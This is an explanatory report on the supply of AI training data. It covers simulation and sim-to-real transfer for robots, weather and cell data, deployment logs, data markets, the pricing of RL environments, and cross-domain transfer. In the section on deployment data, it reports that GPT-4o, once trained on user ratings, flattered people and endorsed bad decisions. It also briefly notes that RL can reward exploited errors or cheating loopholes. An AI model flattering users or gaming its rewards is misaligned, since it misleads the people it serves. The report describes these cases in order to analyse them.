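Robots can also learn from their own attempts. In *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first trained models on human video to predict the effects of a movement and judge how close a task was to completion. When a robot failed, these models proposed and ranked corrections, and the results became training data for the next round. Average success on seven real tasks rose from 40% to 81% without human intervention. No simulator could match the fidelity of this data, but robots can only collect it in real time, and anything they break costs money to repair or replace.

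Physics simulation largely removes the limit on the volume of training data. In 2021 researchers at ETH Zurich and NVIDIA simulated thousands of four-legged robots at once on a single graphics chip and trained them to walk on flat ground in under four minutes. The resulting controller worked on a real robot.

| Source | Main cost | Volume | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | A robot and an operator for every hour | About 10,000 hours in a year at Physical Intelligence | Operators often cannot feel the object |
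| Human video | Wearable cameras and the wearer's time | A million hours at NVIDIA | No record of forces, and hands differ from grippers |
| Robots' own attempts | Robot time, wear and breakages | Seven tasks in the study by Chen and colleagues | Slow, and needs some early successes |
| Physics simulation | Computing power and people to build scenes | Thousands of robots at once | Inaccurate contact between objects |

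### Why walking transfers better than handling

Liu and David explain that simulators leave out details such as friction, air resistance and sensor delays, and that a model trained in one inherits the resulting errors. A common remedy is domain randomization, in which developers vary the simulated world so widely that the real world looks to the model like one more variation. They might change the lighting and colours for a robot that relies on cameras, or the weights and friction for one that pushes objects.

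Another remedy is to fit the simulator to recordings of the real robot. In the simplest version, described in Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, developers choose the settings *e* that minimize

Σ |*x*ₜ₊₁ − *f*(*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ, *e*)|²

where *x*ₜ is the robot's recorded state at time *t*, *u*ₜ is the command it received and *f* is the simulator's prediction of the next state. If the real leg swings a little more slowly than the simulated one, for instance, the best fit may include more friction in the joint.

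Developers often train walking controllers in two stages, according to lecture slides from Stanford (2026). A "teacher" controller first learns by RL with access to information that is known exactly only in simulation, such as the friction under each foot. A "student" then learns to imitate the teacher using only what a real robot can sense, the recent history of its joint and body movements. If a foot has just slid further than expected, the student can infer that the ground is slippery and adjust.

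Walking suits these methods because most of what matters stays the same. The maker knows the robot's dimensions and weight, the robot touches the world mainly with its feet, and a few numbers describe most ground well enough. The robot can usually correct a small error in one step on the next.

Small errors matter more when a robot handles objects. Objects differ in shape, stiffness and surface, and a hand may touch one in several places at once. A plug that is a millimetre out of line may not go in. *ConCent* (2026) reports that both randomization and fitting often fail on tasks with this much contact. Its method adjusts the simulated contacts to match one real demonstration, then has the robot practise in simulation while staying close to those contacts. This improved transfer on tasks such as inserting a part.

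In a small comparison, *InstructMove* (2026) trained the same pretrained robot model on 200 demonstrations of picking up objects, either real or simulated, and tested it 50 times on a real two-armed robot.

| Training demonstrations | Reached the object | Lifted it |
|---|---|---|
| 200 real | 19 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| 200 simulated | 26 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| 2,000 simulated and 200 real | 34 of 50 | 18 of 50 |

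With only 50 trials, the gap between 19 and 26 could be due to chance. Simulated demonstrations were still at least competitive with real ones, and a large simulated set combined with a small real one did best. Any advantage of simulation showed up in reaching, where the robot moves through empty air, but not in lifting, where it has to grip.

*SARI* (2026) divides the work the same way. It simulates the robot's approach to an object from many positions, stops just before contact, and collects the contact itself on a real robot. This reserves real recording time for the part the simulator gets wrong.

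### Vedder's case for simulation after imitation

The robotics researcher Kyle Vedder thinks robots will follow the path of language models. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, he expects large-scale imitation followed by RL in simulation.

He argues that imitation alone leaves a robot unreliable, and that people can't stand by to correct it on every new task. Language models had a similar weakness until developers began scoring them on results, which rewarded them for noticing and recovering from their own mistakes.

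Vedder has "a high degree of confidence" that developers will record real scenes, rebuild them in a traditional simulator, let the robot practise there and then return it to the real world. By "traditional" he means a programmed physics engine, not a world model learned from video. Learned video models may capture more about how things look and move, but Vincent Sitzmann of MIT says in MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models* that they output only pixels, and "pixels don't control a robot".

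Some recent results support Vedder. In July 2026, the company World Labs reported in *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* that controllers trained entirely in rebuilt scenes transferred directly to several kinds of robot and task, and that tests in the simulator predicted which controllers would do better on real hardware. But World Labs develops this technology, and its example of packing boxes with two arms probably demands less precision than inserting a plug.

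The comparison with language models is weakest on fidelity. When a coding model runs a program in training, it gets the program's real output, whereas a simulated gripper gets an estimate of how real rubber would behave. Vedder's order of training still makes sense, because imitation raises the success rate enough for RL to find successes to reinforce. A modest number of real recordings can also correct the simulator where it is least accurate.

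### Weather: a simulator corrected by measurements

Weather forecasters have had both a simulator and measurements to correct it for decades. Their programs solve the equations that govern air, heat and moisture. The European forecasting centre ECMWF also runs such a program over old measurements from balloons, ships, aircraft and satellites to reconstruct the most likely state of the whole atmosphere at each hour. The program estimates conditions where measurements are missing, and the available measurements keep its errors from building up. ECMWF's current reconstruction, ERA5, goes back to 1940.

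Google DeepMind trained its GraphCast model on 39 years of this record, in six-hour steps. That gives

39 × 365 × 4 ≈ 57,000

snapshots, each covering about a million points on the globe. Every snapshot supplies the right answer for the one before it, just as the next word does in pretraining. Reality then grades each new forecast within days.

Reconstructions tend to blur a hurricane's strongest winds. For the cyclone model it introduced in 2025, Google DeepMind therefore added records of nearly 5,000 observed storms from the previous 45 years. The model was published in *Nature* in August 2026. The news agency AFP reported in November 2026 that its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts (*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*). In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), Michael Lowry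 compared the model with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center for the season up to 6 September. He found that it predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about as well.

These results fit the view that data supply governs progress, since public agencies had already spent decades collecting the data for their own purposes. Forecasting also has an advantage over most work because a forecast doesn't change the weather, so a model can learn from past records alone. A model that chooses actions has to predict what each action would cause, which a passive record may never show.

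### Cells: no simulator to start from

Drug researchers want to know what a cell will do when they interfere with it, but they have no accurate simulator. Scientists have simulated a bacterium stripped down to fewer than 500 genes, but a human cell has about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and nobody has measured most of the reaction rates of the proteins they encode.

The data therefore have to come from experiments. Researchers treat cells with a drug, or switch off a gene, and then measure which genes are active in each cell. The usual method destroys the cell, so they can't observe the same cell before and after. They have to compare large groups of treated and untreated cells.

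The American company Tahoe Therapeutics published one of the largest such datasets in 2025, with measurements of 100 million cells. It covers 1,100 drug treatments in 50 lines of cancer cells, or about 55,000 combinations, with about 1,800 cells for each. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation, announced a project the same year to reach a billion cells. Even that would cover only a small share of the possible experiments. Switching off every pair of human genes once, in a single type of cell, would take 200 million experiments.

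Models' ability to predict from such data was still modest in 2025. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested how well seven neural networks predicted the effects of switching genes on or off. For pairs of genes, none of the networks beat a simple baseline that added together the effects of changing each gene alone. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, reported the same year that its State model outperformed simple baselines on large datasets. State was trained on data from more than 100 million treated cells, which suggests that the shortage of experiments explains at least part of the other networks' failure.

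AI has advanced quickly in areas of biology where experimental data already existed. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century. No comparable archive exists for how cells respond to treatment, and faster computers can't shorten the hours or days that cells take to respond.

### Whether more computing power means more data

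Genewein and colleagues argue that wherever a good enough simulator exists, or AI coding assistants can help build one, the supply of simulated data "straightforwardly scales with more or faster compute". Coding agents now produce replica websites by the thousand, which supports this claim. Genewein and colleagues also cite Google DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which learned from a very large set of automatically generated tasks. The tasks had simple rules, and most of their difficulty came from the behaviour of other agents.

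Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, object that computing power can amplify verified information about the world but cannot supply it. They argue that independent confirmation of facts, such as a payment that cleared or a shipment that arrived, is running out. They predict that real commercial platforms will be better training grounds than pure simulation if the platforms' responses are reliable and checkable. Both authors work at Alibaba, which runs such platforms. The search agents trained by Alibaba's Qwen team are a counterexample to the prediction as a general rule, though their simulator first learned from millions of real interactions.

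Where a simulator's rules are complete and correct, more computing power produces new knowledge. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of chess, and it found strategies that they didn't know and could not have taught it. Those strategies followed from the rules, but finding them took an enormous amount of computing. The common objection that a simulator contains only what its designers put in is therefore too strong.

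Where a simulator's rules are wrong or missing, it produces more of the same error. Ding and Wang calculate that if each step in a six-step purchase goes right 90% of the time, the whole purchase succeeds only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). Likewise, if each simulated response has a 90% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, nearly half of all six-step rollouts contain at least one error. Running more rollouts doesn't change that proportion, and RL may favour those in which an error raised the reward.

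Genewein and colleagues accept much of this. They note that nobody can simulate novel organisms or complex weather precisely over longer periods, and that AI systems will have to test new scientific ideas against physical reality at the speed of the experiments. Their claim is therefore strongest for software, where the rules are already written as code, and for the movements of a robot's own body. It is weaker for a robot's grip, where each new material needs some real measurements. To simulate the effect of an untried drug, or the customers in Reed's argument, developers would already need to know the rules they want the data to reveal.

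## What deployment and paid experts can supply

No automatic check or simulator can determine whether a particular late-paying customer will pay. Developers can learn about such cases from records of AI systems at work, or from people who have dealt with hundreds of similar customers. Records from a popular product cost very little each, but the product's customers may not let a developer train on them. Experts will sell what they know, usually for hundreds of dollars or more per training task.

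### How use becomes training data

To train on deployment data, a developer logs the information the system had, what it did and what happened next. The developer turns each outcome into a reward or a correct answer, trains a new version on many such records, tests it and releases it. Logs of the new version's work then provide the next batch of training data.

Code completion suits this loop particularly well. Cursor, an American company, makes a code editor with a feature called Tab that predicts the programmer's next edit. In September 2025 Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day. Each suggestion got a verdict within seconds, because the programmer either accepted it or kept typing. Cursor explained its rewards with a simplified example, in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion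 with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. This training needs reactions to the current version, because older versions made different suggestions. Cursor took one and a half to two hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

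Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026) write in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that user data lets Cursor and its rival Windsurf train competitive models without a large laboratory's resources. Barber and Denain note that companies like Cursor also build training tasks from this data. A request that the model handled badly is a realistic task, even if nobody recorded the right answer.

A quick reaction can be misleading, however. A programmer may accept code whose bug comes to light a month later. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, after it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards for GPT-4o. The updated model flattered people and endorsed bad decisions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. It concluded that the ratings had probably weakened the other rewards that limited flattery. Coding companies can guard against this better than most other companies because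 they can also see whether the programmer deletes the code an hour later or the tests fail.

### Driving fleets

A self-driving car records what its sensors detected, what it planned to do and how everyone nearby then moved. Much of this data needs no human labelling. If the software predicted that a cyclist would turn left and she rode straight on, the correct answer is in the log a second later. The car's own driving is harder to grade, because most journeys end safely whether or not the car drove well.

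Tesla gets some of those grades from its customers, who supervise the software as it drives and had covered about seven billion miles this way by the end of 2025. When a driver takes over, the log records where the software may have been going wrong and what the driver did instead. But people also take over because they are in a hurry or have changed their minds about the route. Tesla's November 2025 safety figures included the distance between major collisions, roughly five million miles, but not how often drivers intervened. That distance depends on how alert the drivers are as well as how well the software drives.

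Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has no driver to correct its cars. They had driven 271 million miles without a driver by the company's September 2026 safety report, according to Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts the growth at about 50 million miles a quarter. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) found from the state regulator's data that the cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. They record traffic just as well on those miles, though they earn no fares.

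Tesla's much larger total did not put it ahead. When it opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, after billions of supervised miles, each car still carried an employee who could intervene. Waymo had by then driven nearly 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo also used more kinds of sensor, detailed maps and a restricted service area, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data. But it suggests that the number of miles is a poor measure of their usefulness, because after thousands of uneventful trips down the same motorway, another adds almost nothing.

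Simulation lets developers learn more from unusual situations recorded on the road. Waymo's engineers can replay a logged encounter with a change, such as a cyclist arriving a second earlier, and see how the software responds. By 2021 Waymo had driven about 20 billion miles in simulation and 20 million on public roads.

Waymo calculates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026)). That works out to about 185 such crashes for Waymo and 1,026 for human drivers, or 0.7 and 3.8 per million miles. An independent study of about 50 million miles found a smaller reduction of 68%, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often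 than human drivers* (2026).

Even a fleet this size is involved in few fatal crashes. The United States has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, a fleet driving 50 million miles a quarter would be involved in one death roughly every five months. Developers can't learn to prevent deaths from so few cases, and waiting for more would be unacceptable, so they have to rely on near misses, hard braking and simulated crashes.

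In November 2026 Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the United States after repeated incidents in construction zones. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California's regulators had called the cars an "imminent hazard". Roadworks are common, but each site has its own arrangement of cones, workers and temporary lanes, and Waymo had offered freeway rides to the public for only about a year. A fleet can have an excellent average safety record and still lack data on a situation that human drivers meet every week.

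### Slow and unclear outcomes

Most work gives a much weaker signal than driving or code completion. A tax adviser may not learn for years whether the authorities accept an unusual deduction. By then, the model that recommended it will be several versions out of date. The record of the case is still useful for training, but the developer can't run the rapid cycle of release and correction that Cursor used.

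It can also be unclear what caused the outcome. Suppose a developer wants to know whether one way of advising on company acquisitions is better than another. If about half of acquisitions succeed and the better advice raises the success rate by two percentage points, then the number of cases needed for each kind of advice is roughly

*n* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the usual success rate and *d* is the improvement. (This is a standard rule of thumb that gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference.) With *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.02, the developer needs about 10,000 acquisitions of each kind. A firm that advises on 100 a year would take two centuries to collect them. Cursor could gather 20,000 reactions in under a minute.

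Experts can judge advice before its outcome is known, as an experienced partner does with a junior colleague's draft, so the developer gets feedback sooner. This feedback is often valuable, but it reflects what the expert thinks is good advice, which may differ from what works.

### Who may train on the records

Anthropic and OpenAI have different training terms for personal and business customers. Anthropic's consumer terms, introduced in autumn 2025, let users choose whether the company may train on their conversations and coding sessions. It keeps the data for up to five years if they agree and normally for 30 days if they don't. OpenAI trains on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out. Both companies exclude business accounts and data sent through their APIs from training by default.

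Developers therefore learn most freely from students, hobbyists and people working alone, and least from large organisations, whose internal work is also largely missing from the web. Deployment may not fill this gap in the data even when a company's employees use AI all day.

Privacy law restricts the supply further. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for training on personal data, and companies generally can't reuse such data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. In the United States, hospitals generally must either get a patient's authorization to share records for a developer's training or remove identifying details. One standard method removes every date more precise than the year. A model trained on the resulting records could learn which treatment a patient received but not whether a fever fell the next morning.

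Owning a product does not guarantee that a company will train its models on how people use it. Kourabi and Patel point out that Google runs Docs, Sheets and Maps, and that its product managers can see how hundreds of millions of people use them. They think internal politics, more than technology, has kept Google from training its models on that behaviour.

### Whether companies will sell what they know

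Companies may refuse to share their private data with AI developers because, Forethought argues, that data often protects them from competition. If a company hands over its records, the developer can sell the resulting skill to the company's competitors. Forethought observes that the winning sales pitch to businesses is currently "we will never train on your data".

It predicts that this resistance will weaken as AI becomes more capable. A model trained on one company's records could create far more value across the economy than the company could alone. The developer could therefore pay the company more than all the profit it expects to make, perhaps in the developer's own shares, and still gain. Today's models create a much smaller surplus, which would explain why few companies sell their records.

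Forethought finds another arrangement more convincing. Under an exclusive contract, the developer would use the company's data to train a model that only the company could use. The company would keep its advantage, which would now lie in the model instead of its employees. Forethought concedes that learning would be slower than if many companies pooled their records, and that the deal could still fail. Managers might not trust the developer, employees might resist training their replacements, and some owners want to run their own business. Forethought thinks that companies in competitive industries would stop refusing once one of them adopted AI.

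The price of a company's data should depend heavily on how many other companies have similar data. Suppose ten accounting firms hold comparable records and a developer needs only three sets. Refusing to sell protects nothing if three other firms sell, so each firm has a reason to accept a modest offer before the rest do. The only manufacturer that knows how to make a particular component is in a much stronger bargaining position. If companies behave this way, developers will get data on common work cheaply and early, while data on rare skills will stay private for longer.

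One reader who replied to Depue's essay doubts that large companies will sell their data. The reader argues that these companies will insist that the developer keep none of it, and will change supplier if they suspect otherwise. The reader would prefer models that learn on the job inside the customer's own systems and send nothing back. Such models would help the customer but add nothing to the developer's next model.

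The companies now selling their data mostly have little left to protect. In June 2026 Warmly, a start-up that made AI agents, announced that the software company HubSpot was buying it. Eight days later Mercor, which recruits experts for AI training, emailed Warmly's founder and offered up to $300,000 for the company's internal chats, code history, files and meeting transcripts, according to *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026). Mercor has also been approaching other start-ups that have closed or found a buyer. Data collected this way will contain a great deal about how young technology companies work, much of it from companies that failed, and very little about how a successful insurer prices a policy.

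In China, some companies sell records of their users' behaviour. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $140 to $430) for one record of a user's actions and around 10,000 yuan for a complete piece of work. It describes the founder of a profitable application company who asked a friend at DeepSeek for technical advice. The friend urged the founder to give up the product and sell its data. According to the same article, cautious companies have a reason not to sell. Four terabytes of data leaked from Mercor, people affected by the leak brought a class action, and Meta suspended its work with the company.

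### Commissioning an RL environment

Paying for new data avoids most of these disputes, because the buyer decides at the start what people will record and who will own it. As *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes, a developer usually runs experiments, finds work its model still can't do, and asks a supplier for practice material.

The supplier's engineers then build the software in which the model will practise. One of Barber and Denain's examples is a copy of the Bloomberg terminal, which financial professionals use to look up market data. The model might have to find the five-year growth rates of a list of companies, and a grader would compare its figures with the correct ones. One copy of an office program can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a programming environment more often contains a single task, because setting up another project takes little work.

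People who know the field write the tasks, the expected solutions and the scoring. Dagher reports that for one recent test suite, Mercor had 256 consultants, bankers and lawyers spend five to ten days each building imaginary firms with internal files and working software, a total of 1,280 to 2,560 days of professional work.

For many contractors the work is less grand and much less secure. iFeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) follows a writer it calls Katya, who turned to Mercor after AI had taken over much of her work in content marketing. She joined several hundred people who were inventing questions for a chatbot, writing an ideal answer to each and listing in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed it. Managers never told her which company's model she was training. They paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it within days.

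Developers can automate much more of the process for code. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a public project that started from 450,000 proposed changes to open-source programs and kept only those with a clear description of the problem and tests to grade a solution. A language model then wrote the installation instructions, and a program ran the tests before and after the known fix to confirm that they could grade an attempt. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the original proposals. A related method produces more tasks by planting bugs in working programs. Both methods need a large stock of existing code with tests, so programming's early advantage in data also makes further data easier to produce.

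A new task then has to pass several checks. If no model can solve it, a second expert may attempt it without seeing the solution, to confirm that it can be solved. The supplier also has to close any loopholes that would reward cheating. Developers retire tasks that have become too easy. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time.

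According to Huxiu, Chinese developers increasingly train a model with and without a supplier's data as a final test, and blacklist suppliers whose data doesn't help. They have good reason to be suspicious, since Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes orders worth 5 million yuan that pass through several subcontractors until each item pays only 1.5 to 3 yuan. In these orders, workers label the first 5% carefully and pad out the rest.

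Careful reviewers also miss faulty tasks. SWE-bench Verified was a widely used set of 500 programming tasks that human developers had screened. OpenAI later examined 138 of them that models often failed, found serious problems in 59.4%, and stopped using the test. The sample was not random, but it shows that faulty tasks accumulate among those that models still fail, because models soon learn to solve the sound tasks and the impossible ones remain.

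A modest number of good tasks can make a large difference. According to EconoTimes, Mercor reported in September 2026 that training an open Qwen model on 1,928 expert-written tasks raised its success rate on 480 separate tasks from 16.1% to 27.3%. Such tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, so a set that size would cost about $0.4 million to $3.9 million. Mercor was advertising its own product and wrote both the training tasks and the test, so the gain may have been smaller on tasks written by others.

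### What a good task is worth

Prices vary with how closely the environment copies real software and how hard the tasks are.

| Item | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One RL task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One supplier's contract | Often six or seven figures a quarter | Barber and Denain |
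| Exclusive use | Four to five times the ordinary price | Barber and Denain |

The premium for exclusive use supports Depue's view that private data can give a developer an advantage. A developer would have little reason to pay four times as much for exclusivity if it expected rivals to copy the benefit within weeks.

Mechanize argues that developers should pay more for each task. In Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, its founders compare the price of a task with the computing power a developer spends on it. They assumed that an attempt at a single task would soon take about 500,000 tokens and that a million tokens cost $15, the price that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, then charged for output from its Grok 4 model. With 64 attempts at each task, one training run costs

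500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 × 64 = $480

per task. If the developer uses the task in five runs, the total is $2,400. Spending only $100 on the task itself would then be like putting cheap tires on a Ferrari, they write. They predicted in August 2025 that developers would be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Mechanize sells carefully built environments, so it would benefit if developers agreed.

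The argument is sound if cheap tasks are much more likely to be faulty and the developer discovers the faults only after training. The cost of each sound task is then

(price + computing cost) / share of tasks that are sound

Suppose that half of all $100 tasks are sound, compared with 90% of $1,000 tasks. If computing adds $2,400 per task, each sound task costs a total of $5,000 from the cheap supplier and about $3,780 from the expensive one. The expensive supplier is the better choice whenever computing costs more than about $1,025 per task.

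Mechanize's estimate of that cost may be too high. It attributes the 64 attempts to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek reports 16 attempts per question, which would reduce the total to $600. The cheap supplier would then cost less per sound task, at $1,400 against about $1,780. Computing also costs a developer less than the price it charges customers, unless it is turning customers away for lack of capacity. And developers can often discard a bad task after a few attempts instead of paying for all five runs. But attempts have been getting longer, which raises the cost. The prices that Barber and Denain gathered are mostly below Mechanize's prediction but well above $100, so developers seem to accept part of the argument.

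### How much developers spend

Depue puts total spending with data suppliers at roughly $7 billion a year, not counting what AI companies spend on their own data teams. He expects more than $100 billion a year by 2030, which would require spending to almost double every year for four years. Depue considers data as important as computing power, so he expects companies to spend a significant fraction of their computing budgets on it. Greenblatt estimates that they now spend only 5% to 10% as much on data as on computing power.

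*揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that develop AI models, and paid roughly two-thirds of the total, some $410 million, to contractors. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. If that number held throughout the period, they earned an average of about $525 a week, or less than 12 hours' pay at the $45 an hour that first attracted Katya. Most of the expertise AI companies buy this way is evidently part-time work.

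Developers have concentrated this spending on programming and, increasingly, on office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One founder told Barber and Denain that AI laboratories look for work that is both valuable and quantifiable. Kourabi and Patel saw spending pick up even in photography, music and design, where work is hard to check. Because developers weigh both value and ease of grading, outsiders can't easily tell which explains the progress that follows.

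The figures for China are less certain. Forbes estimated that China's six largest developers spend $500 million a year with American data companies (published on 5 August 2026, according to Roko's Basilisk's *The $500M Side Door*). The figure came from two entrepreneurs, who said they got it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers data labelling in general, and EconoTimes notes that Forbes gave no separate amount for RL environments. Huxiu puts China's core budget for high-end data at only one to two billion yuan, at most about $290 million. Either that budget excludes foreign purchases and simpler labelling, or at least one of the estimates is wrong.

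Other reporting confirms this trade. In November 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk named nine American companies in connection with work for Chinese developers, and said data it had reviewed indicated that Mercor sold programming environments to Alibaba. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year to win more customers, including Chinese ones. Kourabi and Patel believe that environments from Surge, another American supplier, played a huge part in improving the Chinese models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6.

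Dagher wants the United States to ban such sales by extending its limits on selling Americans' personal data to China. He argues that enforcement would be practical because a few suppliers dominate the market and each has only a handful of large customers. He also reports that an American researcher who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in spring 2026 found "almost no data industry" there. If that is right, a ban would be an unusually direct test of how much expert data matters, because Chinese developers would lose much of their supply while keeping their chips and researchers.

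## Whether training in one domain improves others

Transfer, where training in one domain improves performance in another, could make the uneven supply of data much less important. Suppose that, without transfer, a year's new data would raise a model's score by 10 points in programming and 1 point in hospital care. If four-fifths of the programming gain transfers to hospital care, the hospital care score rises by 9 points, nearly as much as programming. If only a tenth transfers, it rises by 2 points and falls further behind.

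Reed and Depue expect something like the second case, while Greenblatt expects something closer to the first. Forethought's argument depends less on which case is right, because it relies on learning algorithms that work in new fields even when trained networks do not.

### Training on mathematics alone

Mathematics suits experiments on whether training in one domain improves others, because answers are easy to check and problems are plentiful. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open-weight models tuned for reasoning. For most of the models that did well at mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other domains. Since the models differed in many ways, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment in which they trained copies of a single base model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, only on mathematics problems. They trained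 one copy by RL, with a reward for each correct final answer, and another by supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate worked solutions written by a larger Qwen model.

| Test | Base model | After RL | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
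| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

The copy trained with reinforcement learning improved on every test in the table. The copy trained by imitation did nearly as well at mathematics but got worse at programming, medicine and following instructions.

The size of the transfer is less certain than its direction. The paper reports an average of 60.0% across science, programming, planning and medicine after RL, but the four scores average 51.0%, up from 30.2%. About two-thirds of that gain came from planning. The base model started so low on planning, and both copies finished so close together, that they may mainly have learned to answer in the format the test expects. Without planning, the average rose from 36.6% to 46.2%. Nearly all of that gain came from science and programming,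 which were probably common in the base model's pretraining data, while medicine gained only 2.6 points.

Huan and colleagues also found that RL changed the model's internal activity and choice of words less than imitation did. This makes sense, because RL reinforces the model's own attempts, while imitation trains it to match another model's wording at every token.

### Domains that need their own data

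In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation", which here means working out what a program does without running it. For each domain, they trained a copy of each of two Qwen2.5 base models by RL on 3,000 examples, then tested every copy on all six domains.

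The model improved at mathematics, programming and science even when the training examples came from other domains. It improved little at logic, tables and simulation unless it was trained on them directly. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the first three domains were common in the pretraining data, so that training in almost any domain helped the model use what it had already learned.

The sharpest contrast was on the Zebra Puzzle, which involves working out who lives in which house from a list of clues. Two models with 7 billion parameters that other researchers had trained mainly on mathematics scored 1.0% and 0.6%. A model of the same size that Cheng and colleagues had trained on all six domains scored 39.4%. The mathematics models still scored about 1% at 32 billion parameters, so a larger model did not make up for the missing training.

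The results for tables were more mixed. On FinQA, which tests calculations from financial reports, one of the small mathematics models scored 37.6%, compared with 34.7% for the six-domain model. On HiTab, which requires reading tables with nested headings, the six-domain model led by 74.2% to 54.1%. Skill in arithmetic seems to have carried over, but finding the right cell in a complicated table seems to have required separate training.

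Difficulty may explain part of the result. Even in mathematics and programming, training on other domains raised scores much less on the harder tests than on the easier ones. The gains were smallest on the tests where the base model scored lowest, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty.

Cheng and colleagues gave their models many attempts at each problem. On the 2024 AIME, the small base model caught up with the RL-trained one at 64 attempts, which suggests that RL had mostly made the model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach. On the Zebra Puzzle, by contrast, RL enabled the model to solve puzzles that the base model still missed after many attempts.

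Earlier experiments support this distinction. Researchers improved Qwen models' performance in mathematics by rewarding them at random, or even for wrong answers, which can't have taught them any mathematics. The same method helped other families of models much less. Many transfer experiments use Qwen models, so their results may overstate how much a typical model would gain.

Training heavily in one domain can also make a model worse in others. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model mainly on difficult mathematics problems instead of the full range of difficulty, its 2024 AIME score was 5.9 points higher, but its score on HumanEval, a test of simple programming, was 9.2 points lower. Training on all six domains together avoided this kind of trade-off and did about as well in each domain as training on that domain alone.

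### From checkable problems to conversation

A developer with plenty of checkable problems would gain most if training on them also improved work that no program can check. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested transfer in both directions. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B on 5,000 prompts each. They trained one copy on competition mathematics with an answer key, and another on open-ended conversation, where a reward model trained on human preferences scored the replies.

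A useful measure of transfer is

*T* = gain from training elsewhere / gain from training in the domain itself

A value of 100% means that the model needed no practice in the domain itself. The results of Yin and colleagues give these values:

| Trained on | Tested on | Gain in points | Gain from the domain's own training | *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | MATH500 (mathematics) | 7.6 | 8.2 | 93% |
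| Conversation | AIME, 2024 to 2026 | 4.0 | 6.6 | 61% |
| Mathematics | Arena-Hard (conversation) | 37.7 | 52.9 | 71% |
| Mathematics | AlpacaEval (conversation) | 25.6 | 56.9 | 45% |

Training on mathematics also raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the prompts contained almost no programming. The score on GPQA, a science test, stayed at 43.4%. Huan and colleagues had found a 15-point gain on GPQA with a larger model, so results from one model may not hold for another.

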